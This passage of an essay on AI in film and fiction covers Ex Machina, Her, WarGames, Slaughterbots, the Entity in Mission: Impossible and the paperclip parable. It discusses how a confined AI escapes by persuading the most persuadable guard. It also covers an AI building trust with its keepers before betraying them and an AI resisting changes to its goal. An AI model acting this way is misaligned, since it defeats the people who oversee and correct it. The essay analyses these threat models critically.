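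Caleb is much easier to persuade than a gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's AI-box game. He sees a face, while a gatekeeper sees only text. A gatekeeper also knows that the other player is trying to get out, while Caleb believes for most of the week that he is an examiner. Yudkowsky notes that a real AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone, but his game excludes this. Caleb is closer to the janitor, since he has no right to release the AI and a gatekeeper does. Nathan picked him because he was likely to help.

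*Ex Machina* therefore gives little support to Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI could win over a determined opponent by text alone. It illustrates a weaker claim that is probably more useful to people guarding an AI, which is that they have to worry about the most persuadable person with access to the locks. The film also lets viewers watch the persuasion happen, which the secrecy rule in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments prevents.

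### The shot that Garland cut

Before Ava boards the helicopter, she speaks to the pilot, which the finished film shows from a distance and without sound. The screenplay instead briefly puts the audience inside Ava's head. Shanahan remembers a direction about waveforms and facial recognition vectors, with the comment that her way of seeing the world is "utterly alien". In Den of Geek's *Ex Machina Had a Freaky Alternate Ending*, Alicia Vikander, who plays Ava, recalls that the pilot's face would have moved while only "pulses and sounds" came out.

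Garland filmed the shot and added provisional effects, then cut it. In Den of Geek's *Why Alex Garland Changed the Ex Machina Ending* (2020), he says the effects did not look right and calls the idea "a bit cute" and "overly leading". Too many viewers already took Ava for a cold, bad robot, and he thought the shot would confirm their opinion. He regards her as a sentient being whom Nathan treats unreasonably. He does not take her lack of empathy for Caleb as proof that she has none, since she may well feel it for Kyoko.

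Shanahan considers the cut very significant. He likes the film's uncertainty about whether Ava is conscious, but thinks viewers of the finished version lean towards the view that she is conscious in a straightforward way. The missing shot might have made them lean the other way. He urged Garland to remove another shot, in which Ava smiles to herself at the top of the stairs, because he found it too human, but Garland kept it. Shanahan guesses that Garland saw the smile as evidence of a mind like ours, because nobody else is there for Ava to deceive.

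Oscar Isaac, who plays Nathan, thought the cut shot would have made people suspect that Ava had been lying all along. He added that a being that experiences the world differently may still be conscious. That is the better reading of the shot, but Garland was probably right that many viewers would only have suspected Ava of lying.

Leaving it out did deprive the audience of a few seconds showing that Ava's face, which Nathan designed, reveals little about how she perceives the face in front of her. Viewers now have to work this out from how she treats Caleb. They can just as easily conclude that she is a heartless woman, or a wronged one, and either way they still think of her as human.

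### Samantha and the thousands of others

Theodore Twombly, the hero of *Her*, writes personal letters for people who cannot write their own. He is about to be divorced when he buys an operating system that adapts to its user. He gives it a female voice, and it names itself Samantha. Jonze first had the actress Samantha Morton speak the part from a soundproof booth on the set. During editing he replaced her with Scarlett Johansson, whose laughter and hesitations make Samantha sound far more alive than HAL. Eric Zumbrunnen, one of the editors, said they wanted a reworked scene to make clear that Samantha was "feeling for" Theodore.

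Samantha is also an AI agent, though the romance makes this easy to overlook. She collects the best of Theodore's letters into a book and gets a publisher to accept it before telling him. She also finds a woman who volunteers to act as her body so that the couple can have sex. The book delights Theodore, but the evening with the volunteer goes badly for everyone. In both cases, Samantha takes several steps in the outside world on her own initiative. The letters concern the private lives of Theodore's clients, and a user less charmed by her might object that she sent them out without permission.

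Late in *Her*, Theodore learns that Samantha is talking with thousands of other people at the same time as him, and that she has fallen in love with hundreds of them. She insists that this only makes her love him more. He is hurt, and the audience needs no technical knowledge to understand why. It is hard to feel anything about the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident, but Jonze makes a number of the same order painful because Theodore hears it from someone he thought of as his.

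The scene is less accurate about copying. A company can run the same chatbot for many users at once, but each conversation ordinarily has no access to the others. Samantha seems to be one mind that takes part in all her conversations and remembers them. This suits a story about infidelity, which needs the same lover to be involved with more than one person. The scene leaves out the stranger possibility that Theodore's Samantha could be faithful to him while thousands of identical Samanthas were faithful to other people.

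*Her* goes further than most films in showing its AI among others of its kind. Robohub's *Ex Machina When Turing Meets Bechdel Test* objects to the "singular nature" of the artificial and alien beings in film, from Frankenstein's creature onwards. In *Her*, Samantha and other operating systems build a "hyper-intelligent" version of the British philosopher Alan Watts, and together they upgrade themselves so that they can think without matter. Soon afterwards they all leave. Samantha cannot explain where they are going, because Theodore would not understand, but the two part lovingly.

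The ending of *Her* is a complete failure of control. A product improves itself beyond its users' understanding and then leaves, and the users have no say in it. This does no harm because of what the systems happen to want, and because their upgrade lets them run without physical hardware. Instrumental convergence would ordinarily give such systems a reason to compete with people for computers and electricity, but Jonze's operating systems have no such reason. A viewer who misses this may conclude that a superintelligence would naturally lose interest in us and leave.

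### The gain and the cost

Both films make persuasion and attachment easy to understand. A written warning that an AI might manipulate its operators is abstract, and readers tend to imagine it happening to someone more gullible than themselves. In *Ex Machina*, Ava manipulates Caleb by doing things people do to one another every day, and most of the audience likes her too. *Her* shows that a user can become dependent on an AI that means him no harm. Jonze had the idea in the early 2000s, after chatting with an online program that was exciting for about twenty seconds before the illusion broke. The chatbots of the 2020s can keep a conversation going for much longer.

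Ava's human form is also part of the plot. Caleb asks Nathan why she needed a gender when she "could have been a gray box", and whether he gave her sexuality to distract Caleb, as a stage magician uses an attractive assistant. In this sense, Garland uses Ava's human form to warn against anthropomorphism. Caleb's question is useful to ask about any product with a friendly voice.

Human characters tend to make audiences ask the questions they ask about humans. Conscious Entities' 2015 review of *Ex Machina* praises the film for its "pretty good grasp of the issues about machine consciousness". Den of Geek treats general artificial intelligence as meaning "true self-consciousness", although a system could be good at nearly every task without being conscious. Garland and Shanahan disagree about how human Ava's mind should seem. Rotten Tomatoes' summary of reviews praises how *Her* portrays modern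 relationships. These are only a few critics and film-makers, and other viewers may have talked about something else. The critics are reading the films correctly, since Garland set out to make a film about consciousness and Jonze drew on his own divorce.

Most of the neglected questions in *Ex Machina* are about Nathan. He has built a prison in which the prisoner, Ava, can cut the power. He gives her a visitor, Caleb, chosen for his sympathy, tells Caleb a false story about the test, and then gets drunk while carrying the keycard. No colleague or regulator is there to object. Nathan also believes that advanced AI was inevitable and that future AIs will look back on humans as we look at fossils, "all set for extinction". This is the film's plainest statement of existential risk. Caleb responds by quoting Oppenheimer, then tries to save Ava.

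Shanahan expects real AI to differ from both its common screen forms. He points out that it need not have a body, and that any body it has need not look human, since a self-driving car is a kind of robot. He grants that an embodied, humanlike AI makes for a better story. That is a fair defence of the films, but it also means audiences will keep seeing the kind of AI that actors can play most easily.

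### An experiment with humanlike language

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. They had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

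Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of excerpts from three articles and answered questions again. Four of the packets were neutral explanations, seven or eight pages long. Two described large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two described recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The two packets on each technology gave the same facts, but only one used anthropomorphic language. For example, one packet on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

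A fifth group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Its purpose was to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the results are ten times as likely if the effect exists as they would be if it did not.

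Humanlike wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the last, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, weakly supported an effect on one, and was inconclusive on the rest, including loss of control.

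After reading the Doomsday packet, people took a darker view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). The results on loss of control were inconclusive, which is a little surprising after a packet about catastrophe. This part of the study had no comparison group, only answers from before and after. The questions on safety testing also differed between the two surveys and always came in the same order, which may explain some of the drop in confidence and makes that result less convincing than the one on society.

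Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, and they used more anthropomorphic language after the Doomsday packet than before it. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is lower than a Bayes factor they call weak in the next paragraph. Either the number or the word "strong" is probably a mistake.

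The study is mildly reassuring for people who write about AI. A single article that says a model "thinks" probably won't change what readers believe about responsibility or jobs, although the researchers don't rule out that years of such language might.

We can learn much less about Ava from the experiment. It changed verbs and nouns in a neutral explanation, while a film adds an actor's face, music and nearly two hours of story. The researchers could also change the wording without changing the facts, but Garland could not have changed Ava's human form without changing the story, since Caleb might never have opened the door for a grey box. So the finding that content matters more than wording doesn't show whether a human face matters in a film. Nor does the study show whether a human form draws attention away from goals and towards consciousness, because none of its five topics was whether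 AI has feelings. To find that out, someone would have to show one audience Ava and another a grey box with the same lines, then ask both what the machine wanted.

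## Films that reached governments: WarGames, Slaughterbots and Mission: Impossible

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* (1983) the day after it opened. The makers of *Slaughterbots* (2017) showed it to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva. President Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) in the months before he signed an order on AI. People often cite these cases as proof that fiction can change policy.

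A film can influence a government by raising a question that officials were not asking, or by adding urgency to work they had already begun. It can also change the content of a policy, but this is much harder to show, because it requires evidence that the policy contains something its drafters would otherwise have left out.

### WarGames and the open telephone line

In *WarGames*, the US Air Force puts a computer in charge of launching nuclear missiles because some officers failed to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager, David Lightman, dials into it by accident while looking for unreleased video games, and picks one called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer displays the simulated Soviet attack at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), where officers take it for a real one. David stops playing, but the computer keeps trying to win. When he asks it whether this is a game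 or real, it asks him what the difference is. To win, it tries to find the codes that launch the actual missiles.

Like HAL, the computer bears no ill will and is only trying to finish a game that David started. He stops it by having it play noughts and crosses against itself. Two competent players always draw, and after a rapid series of draws the computer runs through its war plans, finds that nobody wins any of them and gives up. The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* quotes its conclusion: "The only winning move is not to play." The ending is more comforting than it should be, because it depends on how the computer keeps score. If its designers had defined winning as losing fewer cities than the enemy, some of the plans would have been victories.

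The break-in had a firmer basis in fact. In a New York Times article, *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) traces it to Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank. In April 1967, just before the Pentagon introduced a forerunner of the internet, Ware warned that skilled intruders could get into any network that people used from unprotected places. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had heard from a hacker about "demon-dialing", in which a modem calls every number in an area code to find other modems. They doubted that the military would leave a computer connected to public telephone lines. Ware, who had helped design the software for NORAD's real computer, told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

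The film reached Reagan through a family friendship. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties. Shortly before the film opened, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a freeway and signalled that he would call her. He then arranged a screening at Camp David for 4 June 1983. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks with the Soviet Union, Reagan put down his notes and described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

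Reagan might have been asking whether a stranger could break into a military computer, or whether a computer could start a war by mistake. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, remembers WarGames as a sobering film about accidental nuclear disaster. But Vessey's staff sent the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew the NSA had long been hacking Soviet and Chinese systems and that those countries could one day do the same to the United States, so he answered the question about break-ins. Neither Kaplan nor MEL Magazine reports an answer about whether a computer could start a war by mistake.

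The screenwriters had taken that danger seriously too. Lasker said that James Hartinger, the general in charge of NORAD, told them over a drink that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take humans "out of the loop" to speed up decisions. Hartinger liked the film's message that people should stay in the loop.

Reagan's question led to memos, studies and, fifteen months later, National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It deals with interception and unauthorised access by foreign countries, terrorists and criminals. The released text contains nothing about computers that decide when to launch missiles, so the film's AI plot had no visible effect on the policy *WarGames* is famous for prompting.

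Even the half about hacking explains less than the story suggests. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA routing sheet dated 7 September 1983. According to the sheet, Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey, which fits Kaplan's account. But the sheet describes the work as a revision of the older policy and does not mention the film. It does note that the draft now covered computers as well as telecommunications, and that the NSA's role had become controversial.

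The addition of computers is the change to the directive most likely to have come from the film. But the directive gives another reason for it, that the distinction between telecommunications and computing was disappearing. Officials updating a 1977 policy could have noticed this without the film. Congress was also working on computer security. A House subcommittee reported on it in April 1984, and GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's audit office, found the directive broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations. Reagan's question probably did more to prompt senior officials to act than to determine what they wrote.

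Kaplan also makes the directive sound more sweeping than it was. He writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the country's computers, including business and personal ones. The directive allowed the NSA's director to examine government systems, but it called for the government only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, still opposed giving such a role to an agency barred from spying on Americans, and he got Congress to pass a law that overrode the directive.

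*WarGames* may have had a more direct effect on Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips of the film at hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws, where it was described as a realistic picture of the threat. The clips probably made an unfamiliar offence vivid to lawmakers, but they may also have encouraged lawmakers to think more about the teenage hacker than about the officers who left the port open.

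People close to the events disagree about how much influence the film had. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's views on nuclear weapons, a claim people also make about the television film *The Day After*. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for David, thinks *WarGames* made the world safer by persuading Americans and Russians to take weapons systems offline, but offers no evidence. Kaplan's narrower claim is better supported. Ware had published his warning sixteen years earlier, and Latham already knew about the problem, but it took a film to get the president to ask about it. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He says many scientists advise film-makers in the hope of frightening the public into supporting a cause.

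### Campaigners and the killer robot

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss *lethal autonomous weapons*, which, once activated, can attack people without further human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. The best-known group in favour of a ban is the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its name gets attention, but it has also been a disadvantage because it sounds like a film.

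The political scientist Charli Carpenter examined how campaigners dealt with this. Scholars often asserted that popular culture affects global policy, but they rarely tested the claim by observing people at work. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and took part in important campaign events. Her sources include two 2014 pieces by the campaigner Mary Wareham, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", which show that at least some campaigners were willing to use science fiction when it suited them.

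Critics accused the campaign of scaremongering. Carpenter tested this charge on 1,000 Americans, as she describes in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference, and most people opposed the weapons under either name. Hou and colleagues later found much the same when they varied the wording of articles about AI. In a comment below her post, Carpenter adds that the campaigners she had spoken to used the name "killer robots" mainly to engage the media, and that this seemed to have worked.

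A reader of the blog had the opposite worry, that the term "killer robots" would make the issue sound like a comic book and help opponents belittle it. Carpenter found no sign of this in her survey either. But the people she surveyed had no reason to belittle the issue, unlike a diplomat whose government wants to keep the weapons.

### Slaughterbots in Geneva

Ware helped two screenwriters who came to him with questions, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has studied AI for 45 years, originated a film himself. Russell (2022) says he did so after more conventional methods had failed. In 2015 he addressed the CCW meeting as an expert. Human Rights Watch had warned that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns, while American and British delegates argued that autonomous weapons would aim more precisely and so protect civilians. Russell thought both sides were missing the main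 danger.

Russell argued that autonomous drones could become a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. Factories might one day make such drones very cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because they need no human supervisor, a few people could launch them all at once. Russell expected this prospect to worry governments unmoved by moral arguments. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted with his speech, but the Americans and British were not.

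Later that year, 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban. Journalists kept illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator, the habit Yudkowsky complained about. Russell thought this misled people and decided the public needed a different picture. In 2017 he made *Slaughterbots* with the film company Space Digital, using funding from the Future of Life Institute.

The seven-minute film *Slaughterbots* imitates a product launch followed by news coverage. At the launch, the chief executive of an arms company shows off a tiny quadcopter and explains how it can kill selected people in large numbers. The news footage shows attacks on the US Congress and on university students in several countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. Weaver (2017), writing for the national security site Lawfare, compares the film to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series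 about technological nightmares.

Most films about AI struggle to explain the technology without stopping the story. *Slaughterbots* does it through a product launch, where a salesman would naturally explain his product. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the presentation was real. The film gives the drones no personality, and Russell compares their autonomy to that of a chess program, whose author starts it but does not choose its moves. The drones do exactly what the people who launched them want, so the film is about the misuse of AI rather than misalignment, and it is a poor guide to systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

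Russell's film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, and said that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch and other supporters of a ban had once estimated 20 to 30 years, while Russell's colleagues in robotics had said "18 months, tops". Russell answers the ambassador by citing the Kargu, a drone that a Turkish manufacturer had unveiled earlier in 2017. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargus "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell takes this to be a fully autonomous attack, although the words he quotes leave unclear whether a person or the drone chose the targets.

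### Scharre's objection and the reply

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also called *Slaughterbots* science fiction, but for better reasons. In an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted by CNAS (2017), he complained that its slick production helps to gloss over "leaps of logic". He agreed that the technology exists. His quarrel was with what happens next in the film. As Mind Matters (2018) quotes him, he thought that it made four doubtful assumptions:

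- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these assumptions questionable at best and, at worst, "completely fanciful".

The film's makers replied in the same magazine with "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'", which the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes. They restated the argument that because autonomous weapons need no supervision, a small number of people can launch an unlimited number of them. They also cited the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people, which was already in mass production.

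The argument about scale is a good answer to Scharre's point about coordination. A large attack is hard to organise partly because it takes many people, and autonomous drones would do most of their work. The argument is weaker against his other points. The Switchblade, with a wingspan of 0.6 metres, is much bigger than the drone in the film, and a government that buys it for use against enemy soldiers has not built a weapon of mass destruction. Even if someone could launch a million drones, we would not know how many would get past nets, jammers or other drones.

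Scharre is probably right that too many things have to go wrong at once in *Slaughterbots*, but Russell's case for a ban doesn't depend on all of them. A government could use a swarm against an ethnic or religious group without any terrorist getting hold of one. The film's vivid plot makes it easy for critics to argue about terrorists instead of the underlying concern, that cheap weapons would let anyone kill on a mass scale. Eden made much the same point about *The Terminator*.

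### What happened to the talks

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had begun three years before *Slaughterbots* premiered, so the film cannot have raised the question there, but it did bring it to many more people. The film soon had millions of views, and Russell noticed that stills from it gradually replaced the Terminator in press illustrations. This was a success for Russell, who blamed the Terminator for much of the public's confusion.

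The film did not overcome opposition to a treaty. In 2021 the United States called for a non-binding code of conduct, and that year's talks failed. Russell blames the American and Russian governments, which had some support from Britain, Israel and Australia. They said a ban was unnecessary, even though a poll in 28 countries found that 61% of adults favoured one.

The closest thing to an effect on policy content is a proposed compromise that was never adopted. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They considered banning only small weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload, as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had done when it banned exploding ordnance below 400 grams. Such a rule would prohibit the drone in *Slaughterbots* but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks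 and aircraft. It follows directly from Russell's worry about small, cheap drones. But Russell had raised that worry with diplomats two years before he made the film, and he does not claim that the film produced the idea.

In 2022 Russell expected the diplomacy to move to the UN General Assembly, where one or two countries cannot block a text. This has partly happened. In December 2024, 166 countries voted there for a resolution that provided for further consultations in New York. Meanwhile, the governments in Geneva asked their group of experts to work out elements of a possible agreement for the CCW's 2026 review conference. At the start of 2026, more than eight years after watching the film, these governments had no treaty.

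### The Entity and Biden's executive order

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is an AI called the Entity. It has no body and can get into almost any network, so Tom Cruise's character, Ethan Hunt, has nobody to chase. The film gives the Entity a human agent, Gabriel, who kills for it and whom Hunt can fight. In Venice, the Entity imitates the voice of Hunt's colleague Benji over Hunt's earpiece and sends Hunt the wrong way. Everyone in the film is after a two-part key to the Entity's original source code, which is in a sunken submarine.

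The faked voice is the best of these devices. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* describes the Entity as an AI that tries to take over global politics by manipulating digital information. That threat is abstract, but anyone can understand the danger of obeying a friend who turns out to be a machine. The key works well for a chase but is misleading about software, which people can copy and which usually has no single original. In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity seizes the nuclear arsenals of one country after another, the same threat that *Colossus* showed in 1970. Hunt's team then traps the Entity in a small storage device, which would have been much harder to do with the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident.

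Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, quotes Reed as saying of the evening that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed's remark suggests that the film added urgency to a concern Biden already had.

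Biden had many other reasons to act. He had seen AI-generated images of himself and his dog, and heard a demonstration of voice cloning, which can turn a three-second recording into a whole fake conversation. His Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had questioned technology executives and civil society groups. He thought the government had acted too late on social media. Labour and civil rights organisations were pressing for protections, the European Union was close to passing its own law, and Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety.

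The order's contents reflect this list. It required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, told a federal agency to write standards for safe AI, and covered privacy, civil rights and workers. The part closest to the film is the guidance on labelling AI-generated content, since the Entity deceives people with fakes. But Biden had already seen and heard real AI-generated fakes, which are enough to explain the guidance without the film.

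Other outlets turned Reed's remark into a much bigger story. The A.V. Club's headline said that Biden started to take AI seriously after the film, and Entertainment Weekly reported that he signed the order "after watching" it, which is true but suggests that the film was the cause. Daniel Drezner went through these reports in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* and found that none of them added anything about the order to the original article. He teaches a course that covers popular culture's influence on policy, so he has no reason to play that influence down. He calls the film's role "modest at best", and suspects that the deepfakes made more of an impression on Biden and the film on Reed.

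The evidence for *WarGames* is much stronger than the evidence for *Dead Reckoning*. Reagan brought up the film himself, asked a named general a question and got an answer. Boak and O'Brien report no question or instruction that followed from the screening of *Dead Reckoning*, only an aide's remark months later. Reagan's directive also outlasted his presidency. Congress had cut back the NSA's role, but a letter from the National Security Council (1992) refers to a revised version that the president signed in July 1990. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

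## Parable and allegory: the sparrows, the paperclip maximiser and Don't Look Up

Russell needed a film company and seven minutes to show diplomats a swarm of drones, but a parable can be told in a paragraph for free. In a famous one from the Bible, the prophet Nathan speaks to King David, who has taken another man's wife and had the man killed. Nathan tells him about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb and served it to a guest. David says the rich man deserves to die, and Nathan answers that David is that man.

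In his parable to King David, Nathan leaves out nearly everything about David's case, including the killing of Uriah. He keeps only the wrong done by a man who has plenty to a man who loses the little he has. David judges the story and then has to apply his verdict to himself, which he can do because he knows what he did. Someone who tells a parable about superintelligence cannot rely on such knowledge, since nobody has seen the case it refers to. Readers may agree about the story and still doubt that it resembles AI.

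### The sparrows and the owl

Nick Bostrom opens his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable about sparrows who are tired of building nests. They imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, an elder, proposes that they look for an owl's egg or an abandoned chick. Scronkfinkle, a fretful one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off to search. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming and find it as difficult as Pastus expected, especially without an owl to practise on. Bostrom does not say how the story ends.

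To apply the fable's verdict to AI, a reader has to accept that the stronger creature will do harm unless the weaker ones have tamed it, that they cannot learn to tame it once it has grown up, and that they may well find the egg before they have learned. If all three are true, it is foolish to fetch the egg first just because that is easier. The fable makes this point about the order of work well, and readers can understand it without knowing anything about computers.

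The parable assumes the danger, and Bostrom doesn't have to argue for it because readers already know that owls eat sparrows. A reader who accepts the owl as a stand-in for AI has therefore accepted the most disputed premise about AI without hearing an argument for it. But an owl's appetite comes from evolution, while an AI's goals come, in one way or another, from the people who build it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom himself saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt.

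The fable is fairer to both sides on whether taming can wait. Many AI developers would side with Pastus, since they study the models they already have, which are weak enough to correct, and hope the lessons will apply to stronger ones. They would say they are raising an owlet, and Scronkfinkle could answer that an owlet's good behaviour is little evidence of how a grown owl will behave. Neither this story nor the parables that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) can settle the disagreement.

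### Paperclips without end

Bostrom's 2003 paper also contains the best-known parable about AI, although it is hardly a story. He first mentions paperclips to show that an AI need not have human motives. A superintelligence might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Later he imagines that well-meaning programmers make a big mistake and build such a system. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

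People now call this imaginary system the paperclip maximiser. It shows harm as a side effect, which *2001*, *Colossus* and *The Terminator* leave out. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference article, explains that paperclips suit the example because they stir little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Readers would blame the war if the AI had orders to win one, but with paperclips they have to look for the fault in how the AI pursues its goal.

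The parable needs five premises:

1. A very intelligent system can have a very silly goal. Philosophers call the general claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, the *orthogonality thesis*.
2. Its makers could give it such a goal by mistake.
3. No number of paperclips is enough for it.
4. It will not let anyone change its goal.
5. Nobody is strong enough to stop it.

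The parable's main achievement is to show that these premises together lead to catastrophe, though none of them involves hatred. It does little to show that the premises are true, but Bostrom argues for some of them elsewhere in the paper. For the fourth, he reasons that an agent whose top goal is X will not choose to want Y instead, because it can see that it would then get less X. He offers this as good news, since a superintelligence that starts out friendly would stay friendly, but by the same reasoning one that starts out wanting paperclips would go on wanting them.

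The paperclip argument assumes a system with one clearly stated top goal. Bostrom recommends building AI this way, and admits that people may not have a top goal. Today's developers mostly don't write one into their models. They train a model on examples and feedback, and nobody can tell exactly what it has learned to pursue. An AI with "paperclips" written at the top of its program is therefore an outdated picture. This is not very reassuring, because a mistake in the goal is harder to find when nobody wrote the goal down.

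Bostrom bases the fifth premise on the superintelligence's better planning and the technologies it might invent. He adds that it might talk its way out of confinement and cites Yudkowsky's AI-box games, though these are weak evidence, as Yudkowsky says.

The paperclip parable also sounds slightly ridiculous, and someone who hears it once may think philosophers are literally worried about paperclips. Bostrom follows it with a subtler possibility, in which a superintelligence creates a world that we would now call desirable but that turns out to lack something essential to human life. The robots in "With Folded Hands" do roughly this. That mistake is much harder to picture, but competent programmers seem more likely to make it than to ask for endless paperclips.

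### Playing the machine

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, who teaches game studies at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips*, a text-based browser game in which the player plays as the AI. It is a "clicker game", in which the player clicks a button to make a number go up and then buys upgrades that make it go up faster. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, two million people had played it by the time Lantz discussed it in an interview.

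The player starts with a small business, making one paperclip per click of a button. The player sets a price, watches demand and buys wire, and soon earns enough for a machine that makes clips on its own. Profits pay for advertising, and later for trading on the stock market. But the AI cannot get more computing power unless people trust it, so it does good works. A cure for male baldness brings 20 points of trust, and world peace brings 12. Anyone who judged the AI by its conduct at this stage would approve of it, but PCGamesInsider.biz quotes Lantz's explanation that these gifts prove the AI's loyalty to its "human keepers", whom it will betray as soon as it can.

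Then the player releases the HypnoDrones, which bring the whole world under the AI's control. Customers and money disappear from the screen. A new counter shows 5.9 octillion grams of available matter, roughly the mass of the Earth, and the player sends out drones to harvest it and turn it into wire. Lantz doesn't show anyone dying, but his program contains a variable called "humanFlag", and when it is zero, the AI uses gifts from its swarm of drones to get new processors.

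After using up the Earth, the AI sends probes into space that copy themselves. In How-To Geek's *A clicker game about paperclips changed how I think about gaming*, a player points out that each probe is made of matter that "used to be people, animals, oceans, cities". Players can give the probes more independence, which makes them more efficient but also leads some to abandon the mission. This change, known in the game as "value drift", gives the AI the same problem with its probes that its makers had with it, and the drifters eventually fight the loyal probes in their billions.

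The universe in Lantz's game contains enough matter for thirty septendecillion paperclips, a three followed by fifty-five zeroes. To reach the full total, the player has to dismantle the probes, the factories and finally the AI's own processors and memory. This illustrates instrumental convergence, which people sometimes mistake for a survival instinct. The AI preserved itself for as long as that helped it to make paperclips, but at the end it can make more by turning its own parts into wire.

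By then the player has wiped out humanity without being angry with anyone. The people had dropped off the screen long before, while the player was thinking about clips per second. Lantz tells players that they are intelligent and yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal". Players notice that the goal is silly and carry on clicking, which is a good answer to people who reject the first premise because they think an intelligent being would notice this and stop. A writer for Vice describes a friend who choked up during the last stage because he was running out of universe, and who asked the writer to hold his hand.

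Yudkowsky praised the game in *Wired* for helping people to understand something "very, very, very not human". That may be too generous, because the compulsion players feel is a human one, which Lantz created with well-timed rewards. The reviewer in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* felt less like the AI than like an amateur researcher lending it computing power. Players can also quit at any time by closing the browser. The game shows that people can devote themselves completely to an arbitrary goal, which makes it easier to believe that another kind of mind might.

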